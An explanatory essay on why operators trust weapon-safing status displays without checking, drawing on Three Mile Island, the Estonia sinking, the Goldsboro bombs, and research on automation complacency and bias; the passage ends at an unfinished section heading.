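# Operator trust in automated status displays: why people accept a report that weapons are safe without checking

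## What does a report that a weapon is safe tell the operator?

Safing a weapon means putting it in a state where it cannot fire or detonate until someone deliberately takes further steps. A switch can open the firing circuit, a pin can hold a moving part still, a barrier can stop an explosion from spreading, or the power supply can be cut. Munitions rely largely on the fuze for this, the component that keeps them safe in storage and handling and sets off the warhead at the target. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation on the US fuze standard, lists catastrophic damage, injury and death as possible results when a fuze arms and fires inadvertently.

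Someone who safes a weapon by hand can usually see or feel the result, but an operator at a control station gets a safing display instead, which may be a lamp, a coloured symbol or the word SAFE. Operators commonly act on that report without checking the hardware. Whether they are right to do so depends first on what the display is connected to.

### From the command to the light

Suppose a launcher stands some kilometres from its operator, whose console has a SAFE button and a green SAFE light. When she presses the button, the console radios a controller on the launcher, which powers an actuator, a small motor that moves a barrier into place to prevent firing. A sensor registers the barrier's position, a second radio message carries the reading back, and software at the console uses it to control the light. Real systems are more complicated, but they have some counterpart to each step, and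 a fault at any step can make the light show the wrong status.

A command to make a weapon safe may never arrive, or may go to the wrong launcher. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of a group of unmanned vehicles that all receive an order to enter a safe state, but one fails to act on it. If the lamp lights as soon as the operator presses the button, she sees SAFE even though one vehicle hasn't carried out the order. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* describes a Navy exercise in which a control team launched a target drone straight at the USS Chancellorsville and then ordered it to turn away. The drone kept its course and hit the ship, and two people suffered minor burns. That accident involved no safing display, so it shows only that a valid order can have no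 effect.

Next, the actuator may lack power, jam, or stop partway, and a barrier that has stopped partway is hard to classify as safe or armed. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a slide presentation, reproduces the definition in the US fuze standard, under which a fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier's position would let the explosion through at a rate of 0.5 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence. Whether the fuze is armed therefore depends on how reliably the barrier would block an explosion, regardless of what the operator ordered.

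Even when a barrier is in the right place, a hazard may remain for a while. *MIL-STD-1901A*, the US standard for rocket-motor ignition, allows devices that store electrical firing energy up to 60 seconds to get rid of it after the arming signal stops. A lamp that turned green when the signal stopped could therefore show "safe" while firing energy remained. The hardware can also end up in a condition that nobody ordered. The Department of Defense guide describes a drone that tries to release a weapon, fails, and comes home with the weapon still on its rack.

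A sensor can work correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the launcher's sensor is on the motor shaft. If the linkage between the shaft and the barrier snaps, the shaft will still turn and the sensor will correctly register a full turn, but the barrier won't move. A sensor on the barrier itself would avoid this fault, though dirt or a stuck contact could still freeze its reading.

The reading then has to cross the data link. For safety-critical messages, the US military's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) recommends a format that identifies the type of message and lets the receiver confirm that it arrived intact. One way to confirm this is a checksum, a number that the sender computes from the contents and the receiver computes again. A checksum catches corruption, but the receiver can't tell how old the reading is unless the message also carries a time. If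 the link drops just after a correct SAFE report and the console keeps showing that report, the light shows the launcher's state from before the link dropped. The handbook adds that timing faults and stale data are difficult to test fully in a laboratory.

Software at either end can corrupt a correct reading. In another Department of Defense example, a research aircraft's flight computer crashed on the ground the day before a flight because code with no safety role had overwritten safety-significant data in memory. A value overwritten in the same way in the launcher's console could turn the lamp green. People also alter software, as in a Navy program described in the *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*. The program left a file editor in its operating system so that maintainers could install patches, and sailors used it to fix problems they were having. One of their fixes also overrode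 a safety interlock, a feature that blocks a dangerous action until certain conditions hold, which could have launched a weapon by accident. None launched, although the handbook rates the potential as very high. Nothing in the account suggests that the sailors knew about the interlock.

The lamp comes last, and its design determines how a fault will mislead the operator. If the lamp glows green for safe, a burnt-out bulb leaves the operator worried about a launcher that may be fine. But if it glows red for armed and stays dark for safe, the operator will take a burnt-out bulb to mean that the launcher is safe.

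### One light, three possible meanings

A weapon's "state" can mean three things. The actual state is the physical condition of the hardware, regardless of what any display shows. The commanded state is the condition someone told the system to enter, which it may not have reached. The sensed state is the condition the system infers from a sensor.

What a green SAFE light means depends on its wiring. If the lamp lights when the operator presses the button, it shows only that the operator has requested the safe state. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread a lamp of roughly this kind in 1979. If the lamp is wired to the sensor on the motor shaft, it shows that the motor has turned. A designer could instead have the barrier complete the lamp's circuit only when it is in the blocking position. This lamp would indicate the actual state about as directly as a lamp can, though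 a short circuit could still light it. All of these lamps look the same to the operator. The Department of Defense guide distinguishes command from condition, and under it an unmanned system should supply "real-time" status on request in addition to the commanded status.

A weapon's actual state can also change without a command. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs, both set to safe, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which summarises an analysis by Sandia, the US weapons laboratory, reports that the breakup pulled out safing pins that normally required human action to remove, and started the fuzing sequence in both bombs. On one bomb, the impact also turned an indicator drum to "armed" but damaged the switch contacts that had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. So even a mechanical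 indicator inside the weapon, with no radio or software in between, did not match the part whose position it was meant to show.

The word "safe" is also ambiguous. The Department of Defense guide describes a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode of operation, so an armed weapon counts as safe while it is engaging a target. The guide's glossary defines a safe state more narrowly, as one in which the system cannot harm people or anything else. A designer who followed the broader description could build a display that reads SAFE while the launcher is armed. Someone about to walk up to the launcher needs the narrower meaning, that the weapon is safed and will stay inert until someone deliberately changes that.

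### False safe and false unsafe

A display gives a false safe indication when it reports that unsafe hardware is safe, and a false unsafe indication when it reports that safe hardware is armed or unsafe. The two errors have different consequences because they lead people to do different things.

When a display falsely reports that a launcher is safe, people approach it, load it, tow it, or let others stand in front of it. The U.S. Army's *A Deadly Day on the Range* describes a fatal mistake of this kind, though with a hand-held weapon and no display. Nobody checked that soldiers leaving a firing range had cleared their weapons. Back at the assembly area, someone who believed a weapon was unloaded pointed it at a soldier and pulled the trigger, killing the soldier.

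A false unsafe indication usually causes a delay while the crew waits, repeats the command, or calls in specialists to deal with a harmless launcher. It can also do more serious harm. Specialists take risks of their own on the way, a unit in combat may go without a weapon it needs, and a crew that has seen many false alarms may begin to discount true ones. But a false safe indication is ordinarily worse, because it leads someone to stand in front of a live weapon. *MIL-STD-1901A* reflects this ranking. Its clause on visual indicators states that "indicator failure shall not result in a false non-armed indication", with no matching ban on false armed indications.

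### Why the operator does not go and look

The Naval Safety Command's *Off Duty Firearm Mishaps VII* tells sailors to always check by sight and touch that the chamber is empty. It gives the example of a sailor who tried to dry-fire his gun with the magazine still in it and shot himself in the foot. With a handheld weapon, this check takes seconds and doesn't depend on any instrument.

The launcher's operator cannot look at the barrier herself because she is kilometres away. It probably sits inside a closed housing, so even a colleague beside the launcher would have to open something to see it. Nuclear weapons lost a similar visible safeguard in the late 1950s, when newer designs sealed the fissile material inside the weapon. In earlier designs, that material stayed physically apart from the explosives until needed. R. N. Brodie wrote in a 1987 Sandia history, published by the National Security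 Archive, that this gave safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner".

Checking a weapon in person is also dangerous when the light wrongly shows it as safe, because the person who walks over is the first to come within reach of a live weapon. The operator may also have no time to check, since someone running several vehicles during a mission cannot stop for an inspection after each command.

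Under the Department of Defense guide, operators should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. The rule covers systems that have been out of sight or out of contact. The guide's examples of verification include both visual confirmation and a health report from the vehicle, so an operator could satisfy the rule by reading the display whose accuracy is in question.

### Trust, reliance and checking

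What the operator does with the light then depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose. For a status display, trust is the expectation that the report is correct. The launcher's operator trusts the light if she believes that green means the barrier is in place.

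Reliance is acting on the report, whether or not the operator believes it. She relies on the light when she sends a crew forward. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator who doubts the report may still send the crew, because her orders require it and she has no other information. A record of operators acting on displays therefore does not by itself show that they believed them. But Lee and See give a reason to expect trust to matter a lot here. Drawing on research about organisations, they write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", which describes the launcher well.

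Calibration is the match between trust and the actual reliability of the report. If the green light is wrong once in a thousand times, an operator who expects one error in a million overtrusts it, and one who expects an error every tenth time distrusts it. Lee and See add a finer measure called resolution, which is how closely a person's trust follows changes in what the system can do. An operator has poor resolution if she trusts the light as much after the launcher has rolled into a ditch as she did in the workshop, even if her estimate is right on average.

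Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, the launcher's operator can see the barrier on camera but stops glancing at it while she steers a second vehicle. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do at a busy control station.

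Automation bias means using an automated report instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the display did not flag it. For example, the barrier slips but the light stays green, so she does nothing. In a commission error, she takes a wrong action because the display supported it, such as sending the crew forward on a green light while the camera shows the barrier out of place. A more recent paper, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describes the bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. That description fits the second example better than the first.

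Independent verification checks the actual state without using the sensor, link, software or person behind the first report. A camera trained on the barrier, with its own radio and screen, would qualify if someone other than the first operator read the picture. A second green lamp fed by the same sensor would not qualify. The usual threat to independence is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats two or more supposedly separate checks. For example, if the camera and the sensor share a power supply, its failure could freeze both the picture and the reading, and they would still agree.

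Few studies in the open literature directly examine weapon safing displays. The design documents record engineering experience, but for armed unmanned systems some of that experience comes from manned aircraft. SAE, an engineering standards body, based its guidelines for designers of these systems (AIR6027A) on weapons carried by manned aircraft. Such documents are good evidence of the faults that engineers have met or expect to meet, but they do not measure how often an operator believes an incorrect status light. Research on trust does measure this kind of behaviour, mostly in aviation, industrial plants and laboratories. Its definitions apply to a launcher unchanged, but its error rates come from different tasks and displays, and from people who faced different consequences.

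## When have displays and hardware disagreed?

Accident investigations fill part of that gap, because investigators can open the hardware afterwards and compare it with what the display showed. Three of the five cases below involve weapons, and the other two involve a nuclear power plant and a car ferry. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because a disagreement is recorded only when someone discovers it, often because something has gone badly wrong. Nobody counts the times a lamp was wrong and no harm followed.

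### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water circuit included a tank called the pressurizer, which held water at the bottom and steam at the top. A relief valve above the tank would open if the pressure rose too far, letting steam and water out through a drain pipe. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could close a second valve in the same line, called the block valve.

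Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds and the pressure dropped. At 2,205 pounds per square inch, 13 seconds into the accident, the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

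The light correctly showed whether the valve was powered, but that indicated only its commanded state, not its actual state. The two matched whenever the valve worked properly, so the operators had little reason to distinguish them. That morning the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, more than a third of the reactor cooling system's capacity. US regulators later ordered plants to correct this kind of indication.

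Two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have remained minor despite the stuck valve. But about two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising fast, and he had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, which makes it harder to control and may break its parts.

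The operators used the pressurizer level to judge how much water the whole system held, but the gauge, though accurate, measured only the water in that one tank. At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve was letting it out. About five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. From then on the level could rise while the system emptied. The reading also appeared to back up the light, since one would expect a shut valve and a full pressurizer in a system with no leak.

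The crew had plenty of evidence that the relief valve was still open. Steam escaping through the valve heats the drain pipe, and the control room had a temperature reading from that pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another called for closing the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. The highest temperature recorded that morning was 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F and later told investigators why he had dismissed them. The pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly, and he recalled earlier readings just over 200°F. He also knew that the relief valve had opened at the start of the accident, so he expected the pipe to take a while to cool.

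Both explanations, a leak and leftover heat, were reasonable, and together they led the crew to dismiss its best evidence about the valve. The plant had been running with the pipe well above 130°F, so the operators were already used to a reading they were supposed to act on. But the leak normally gave a reading of about 200°F, which doesn't account for 285°F, and leftover heat should have faded over two hours.

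At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. A few minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst and let more water onto the floor. Someone in another building phoned Frederick to report that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the sump, and the control-room computer showed the same figure. Frederick didn't know where the water was coming from. Because it might be radioactive, he sensibly recommended shutting off the pumps that were moving it out of the building.

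Shortly after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared the shaking would damage the pumps or piping, and by 5:41 they had shut all four down, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. In each of these episodes the crew dealt with the symptom without reconsidering their belief about the valve.

Investigators blamed much of this on training, which had not prepared the crew to recognise a leak of this kind. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found the pressurizer level high and the pressure low, a combination he had never seen. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, which also made it hard to think in the control room. Craig Faust, the other operator, later told investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

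Separately, someone had left two valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators closed, or had closed them by mistake. The control panel displayed this correctly, with one light for each valve. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Nobody discovered for eight minutes that no water was getting through. Faust then scanned the panel, found the closed valves and opened them. The delay made no significant difference to the damage, but it added to the confusion. It also complicates the usual lesson of Three Mile Island, that the plant needed a better light, because both of these lights were correct and nobody acted on them at first.

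It is still unclear why the crew closed the block valve at 6:22. Soon after 6:00, Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's representative at the plant, asked over the telephone whether the valve was shut. Kunder said he didn't know and sent someone to find out, and the answer came back that it was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. In the first two accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent two hours in the control room believing that the relief valve was shut. In the third, the crew closed the block valve without having worked out what was wrong. No account describes an operator looking at the light again and realising what it measured. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

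A SAFE lamp wired to the operator's button has the same defect, but a launcher may produce less evidence that the lamp is wrong. An open valve on a reactor heats pipes, floods floors and shakes pumps, whereas a barrier stuck halfway in a launcher may have no noticeable effect until the weapon fires. The launcher's operator would have fewer warnings to explain away, but also fewer chances to catch the mistake.

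### The ferry Estonia, 1994

A display can also measure real hardware and still miss the fault. The car ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic on 28 September 1994, killing 852 of the 989 people on board. Vehicles drove in through the bow, which had an outer visor, a movable section of the ship's nose, and behind it a ramp that folded up to close off the car deck. After noises at the bow that night, the crew checked the indicator lights and found nothing wrong.

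Meanwhile, the waves were breaking the bow apart. Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau (2025), in *Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA Accident*, concluded that the ship sank because the bow structure failed. The visor came off first, leaving an imprint on the seabed a little under 0.9 nautical miles from the wreck. The ramp came open and the sea poured onto the car deck. Hull samples ruled out a collision or an explosion, theories revived by a 2020 film that showed a hole in the starboard side of the hull. The damage matched the ridge of rock under the wreck. Calculations also indicated that the ship should not have developed such a heavy list so quickly if the water had come in below the car deck.

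The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Notes, Observations and Findings Regarding Ro-Ro Passenger Vessel ESTONIA* (2025) shows what the ramp's light measured. Four hydraulic locks held the ramp shut, each with a pin that slid out of the hull and into a housing on the ramp. The panel was designed to show green only if the pins were fully extended. The locks were inside the wing houses, compartments on either side of the bow opening, and nobody on the car deck could see or reach them. The hooks that also held the ramp were even harder to inspect, because a sailor had to go into the wing house, climb up a deck and pass between the anchor-chain locker and the outer hull. The light replaced an inspection that was awkward at any time and presumably worse at night in heavy seas.

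A green ramp light therefore showed where the locking pins were, but not whether the pins and housings were strong enough for the load or what condition the visor in front of them was in. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority concluded that the ramp was locked when the accident happened and that the hooks were in place when the sea tore it open. So the light could have been right, or very nearly right, until the ramp gave way.

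Some doubt remains about the lower lock on the port side. Its pin sometimes failed to extend fully, and the crew normally pulled it back in and tried again. In 1994 a diver estimated that the pin was sticking out about 3 cm, out of a full travel of about 15 cm. If it had been like that in Tallinn, the panel would not have shown green and the ship should not have left. But the pin could also have moved inwards while the ramp was breaking open, so its position on the seabed doesn't establish where it was at departure. The conclusion about the green light also assumes that the sensor was working.

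The visor had three hydraulic locks of its own. A lamp connected to such a lock has the same weakness as the ramp's light, because the bolt can stay fully extended after the fitting it held has torn away. The visor also had two manual locks, which the crew did not routinely use and had no instructions for. Calculations showed that the manual locks would not have held the visor on at that speed in that weather.

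Besides the noises, water at the bow might have alerted the crew, but on this ship its meaning was uncertain. The wall on either side of the ramp had openings, and the doors behind them were only grilles, so the bow had never been fully weathertight. In bad weather, water that got past the visor could reach the car deck even with the ramp up. Witnesses recalled water there on earlier voyages. The Swedish investigators found that these openings had no influence on the sinking. Still, anyone used to some water on the car deck would have had trouble recognising a small amount as a warning, much as Zewe had trouble with a drain pipe that always ran hot. No evidence shows that anyone on the *Estonia* reasoned this way that night.

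The case suggests that a sensor on a weapon's safing pin can't establish by itself that the weapon is safe. Suppose a crew drops a launcher while unloading it, and the fall cracks the part that the pin is supposed to hold. The pin is still fully in, so the display correctly reports it as engaged, even though the part can now move. The designer intended the light to show whether someone had remembered to put the pin in.

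### Goldsboro, 1961

After two hydrogen bombs fell near Goldsboro, the arming switch on one showed "armed" and the switch on the other showed "safe", but the bomb that showed "safe" had come closer to exploding. Popular accounts sometimes merge the two bombs, which the National Security Archive calls Weapon 1 and Weapon 2.

The breakup pulled out safing pins on Weapon 1, including those on the generator that supplied electric power. The bomb then came down almost intact, but it did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, said a few years later that only the failure of two wires to cross had averted a nuclear explosion.

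Weapon 2's parachute did not work as it fell, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, a necessary step in arming, and the bomb was not close to detonating. This was the bomb whose drum turned to "armed" and whose switch contacts were damaged.

The indication on Weapon 1 is in some ways more troubling than the drum on Weapon 2, because it was correct. The switch was at "Safe" both on the runway and after the crash, but the breakup had undone several of the other safeguards against a detonation. A two-position indicator reads the same whether all of a weapon's safeguards are working or only one is left. The last safeguard, the switch itself, was not sturdy, since the same type of switch had failed in other incidents and the impact on Weapon 2 showed that a crash could turn it.

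Nobody was relying on either indicator while the bombs fell, but a wrong reading might have misled the crews who came to recover them. The drum on Weapon 2 erred on the side of caution, since it showed "armed" on a bomb that could no longer fire through that switch. This seems to have been luck, as nothing in the published summary suggests that the designers had arranged for a damaged switch to read "armed". The recovery crews had reason to be careful anyway, because the conventional explosives in such a bomb could go off and scatter plutonium.

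Investigators from Sandia and other nuclear agencies examined the crash and took some components back to Sandia for analysis. There they could compare the drum with the contacts behind it. Their report dates from February 1961, and the Archive published it in 2014.

In 1958, before the Goldsboro crash, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper safety controls, the chance of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". General Thomas Power, who commanded the US nuclear bomber force, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" in 1959, partly because of the controls in the cockpit and a rule that two people had to be involved. Those controls dealt with what a person might do, by mistake or on purpose. When the aircraft came apart at Goldsboro, the lanyards, cords meant for pulling out the safing pins, pulled the pins out. The Sandia analysts urged the military to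 speed up a programme that was already removing the lanyards.

This is the only one of the five cases in which investigators took apart a nuclear weapon's own indicator after an accident, so it is directly relevant to weapons in a way that cases from other industries are not. But the hardware is more than sixty years old, and a crash is an extreme test of any instrument. The case is mostly useful for judging a weapon's condition after a violent accident.

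### The frigate Niels Juel, 2024

On 4 April 2024 the Danish frigate *Niels Juel* was carrying out a mandatory test of its Harpoon anti-ship missiles in harbour at the Korsør naval base. A Harpoon is launched by a solid-fuel booster rocket, which drops away once it has burnt out, and a jet engine then powers the missile. The Danish Armed Forces announced that the booster on one missile had been activated during the test and that the crew could not deactivate it. Their statement, quoted in The War Zone's *Harpoon Missile Malfunction On Danish Frigate Closes Part Of Baltic Strait*, warned that the missile might launch and fly several kilometres. The warhead was not armed and the jet engine would not start, so the danger was that the missile would fall on someone.

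Korsør is on the Great Belt, the main shipping route between two of Denmark's largest islands. The military declared a danger area that extended 5 to 7 kilometres from the base and about 1,000 metres up. It closed the airspace and asked ships to wait or drop anchor. The Great Belt Bridge was outside the area and stayed open to traffic.

Specialists from the defence ministry's procurement agency spent the afternoon trying to find out whether the booster had really armed or the electronics had produced a false error message. They ran a number of different tests. That evening the Danish Defence Command announced the result, which The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile* (2024) quotes: "it was established that the booster was not armed". The strait reopened at about 8 p.m. (An English version of the closing statement on Seawaves puts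 the incident on 30 March, which is wrong. Defense News' *Denmark fires chief of defense, runs into more naval issues* (2024) gives the correct date.)

The finding makes a false error message the likely explanation, but the quoted statements don't describe the fault or what the crew saw on their console. The announcement would fit either a warning that the booster was armed or a deactivation command that the crew sent but never saw confirmed. In the second case, the display would have shown nothing false, and the crew would have treated the booster as armed because no confirmation came. The statement also said there was "no longer" a risk of launch. This could conceivably mean that there had been a risk earlier, but the more natural reading is that there had only appeared to be one.

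The crew had good reasons to believe the booster was live. The test was meant to activate it, so the report was plausible, and they couldn't look through the launch tube to see whether the ignition circuit was ready to fire. Acting on the report delayed ships and aircraft for some hours, while ignoring it risked putting a missile into a busy strait. The War Zone notes that accidental launches of anti-ship missiles are extremely rare but have happened, with disastrous results.

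Politics may also have influenced the decision to close the strait. The day before, the defence minister had dismissed Denmark's chief of defence for failing to report weapon faults on a sister ship, the *Iver Huitfeldt*. That ship's air-defence missiles had been out of action for half an hour during a drone attack in the Red Sea. No published account connects the two events, but the dismissal would have given officers a reason to report a missile problem.

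### F.E. Warren Air Force Base, 2010

In October 2010, the launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The missiles sit in underground silos far from the crews. Five launch control centres, each normally responsible for ten missiles, monitor them by sending electronic queries to check each missile's health and status.

Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early evidence pointed to a mechanical part in the main communications system as the cause of the failure. Queries had got out of step and jammed the network, like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel. The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. They moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre and soon had the other centres back on the network, except for one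 that stayed offline for further study.

During those 45 minutes the problem was in the queries and replies, and a missing reply does not show whether the missile has a fault. Thomas said that the missiles were unaffected, that there was never a danger of an unauthorised launch, and that there was no sign of tampering. He also said the crews had other safety and security systems available throughout, and he denied press reports of a complete loss of communications. He was speaking for the organisation that ran the missiles, only days after the event, so the claim that the hardware was fine depends on the Air Force's own account.

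All five control centres used the same communications network, so one failing part could disrupt them all. This was a common-cause failure, and it meant that for this fault the centres were not five independent ways to check on a missile. Thomas said Air Force experts thought the failure resembled incidents at two other missile bases, in Montana and North Dakota, in the late 1990s.

The crews at least knew they had lost contact. If their consoles had kept showing each missile's last good reply, the crews would have had no reason to look for a fault.

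### Sorting the failures

| Case | What the display measured | Actual state of the hardware | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Power to the relief valve | Valve stuck open | Command shown as state |
| *Estonia* | Whether the ramp's locking pins were fully extended | Bow structure breaking up | Wrong thing measured |
| Goldsboro, Weapon 2 | Position of the switch's indicator drum | Switch contacts damaged, bomb not close to detonating | Damaged indicator |
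| *Niels Juel* | Not described in the published statements | Booster not armed | False unsafe indication |
| F.E. Warren | Missiles' replies to status queries | Unaffected, according to the Air Force | Lost signal |

The types overlap. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island measured the wrong thing, and the damaged drum on Weapon 2 also gave a false unsafe indication, at least about its own switch. Unlike the other labels, the one for the *Niels Juel* describes the direction of the error but not its cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A sensor on the relief valve itself would have exposed the fault at Three Mile Island, but a better sensor on a locking pin would not have helped the *Estonia*, and no sensor on a missile helps while the network is jammed.

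In the two recent weapon cases, the crews did not assume that the weapons were safe. The Danish military cleared a strait and brought in specialists, and the crews in Wyoming traced the fault and moved control of their missiles. But neither group had a display reporting that the weapons were safe. The crew at Korsør had an indication of danger, and the crews at F.E. Warren had lost their normal status reports. Both situations call for action, whereas the lights at Three Mile Island and on the *Estonia* gave people a reason to stop checking. The two cases therefore do not prove that weapon crews are less trusting than reactor operators or sailors.

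Alarming reports aren't always checked either. In 2003, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats. But at Korsør there was time to check, and the false report prompted tests that exposed the error. A false report that a weapon is safe prompts no tests, so the error can remain until the weapon goes off or somebody inspects it for another reason.

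## Why do people stop checking a display that has usually been right?

An operator who has seen the SAFE light come on several hundred times, and has never found the barrier out of place, has learned that checking takes effort and turns up nothing. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain that operators like her tend to stop checking mainly because their attention is limited. The vehicle she is steering needs a response every few seconds, while the light hasn't needed one for months, so she watches the vehicle. She may still say, if asked, that lights can fail.

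Their review of experiments found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not remove it. This fits the attentional account, because in each extra session with a reliable display, operators who check it find no errors.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop that could gradually lead an operator to stop checking. A correct report raises her trust in the display, and as her trust grows, she puts less effort into cross-checking. As long as the display keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences, which encourages her to check even less. When she notices the display failing, a second loop sharply lowers her trust.

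An operator may not notice when a SAFE light is wrong, so the second loop may never start. She can therefore come to believe from experience that the light is more reliable than it is.

### Steady automation and busy people

In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures in an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when the reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or variable.

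The second result is the better evidence for the attentional account, because people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. If they had decided that the automation was good enough, they should have missed failures even with nothing else to do.

Engineers want a SAFE light to be equally reliable every day, but people did worse when reliability was constant. That doesn't justify building an erratic light, which would produce more errors to catch. The finding does suggest that the operator's other duties matter a great deal. An operator who watches one launcher and its camera has a fair chance of seeing the barrier slip, but a much poorer one while also steering a second vehicle. The 20-minute figure probably doesn't transfer, because it comes from continuous monitoring, and a launcher's operator may look at the light only a few times a day.

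### Following an aid against perfect instruments

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, which Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. Their main task was to keep a symbol centred on a moving target with a joystick, which took nearly constant attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone. The gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, whether or not they had noticed.

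Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map that they knew to be accurate contradicted each one. That is 65 percent of the wrong instructions, a figure mistaken in some later summaries for the share of participants who made this error. Only one participant obeyed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent obeyed all six.

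Missing an unannounced event was an omission error, and following a wrong instruction was a commission error. The launcher's operator could make either error by relying on her SAFE light.

On average, the students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, which suggests that they did not trust it too much. The aid announced 94 percent of events, but their average estimate afterwards was 81 percent. It also gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, and they guessed 82 percent. Yet they went on obeying it when better instruments contradicted it. An operator may therefore fail to check the SAFE light even if she has a low opinion of it.

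How the students saw their own role may explain more. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map obeyed more of the wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). Those who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to obey fewer of them. (In her discussion, Skitka describes this relationship the other way round, but the correlations in her table are negative.) The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

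The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That total counts a missed gauge and a missed map point equally, which is reasonable in a simulator. For a launcher crew, though, the harm from one wrong SAFE light could far outweigh the time saved by hundreds of correct ones.

### Pilots and a fire that wasn't there

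Students flying for course credit have little at stake, so professional pilots are a useful comparison. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false engine-fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down in response, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire.

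This experiment shows that professionals will act on an automated warning without support from other instruments. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a false report of safety. An airliner can usually fly on with one engine shut down, whereas a real fire could destroy it, so a pilot has good reason to act before investigating. The pilots took the cautious course by acting on the false warning, but an operator shown a false report of safety would have to doubt the display to be cautious.

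The pilots' memories may be more relevant to weapons. Some pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, which the researchers called "phantom memory". After an accident, an operator might sincerely but wrongly remember seeing the barrier in place on the camera, so an investigator would do better to check the recording.

Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on either the wings or the tail. An automated aid identified the type of icing, and one version also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with none. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

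A false SAFE light could leave a crew worse off than no light, because without a light they would presumably treat the launcher as armed until someone inspected it.

### People who looked and still got it wrong

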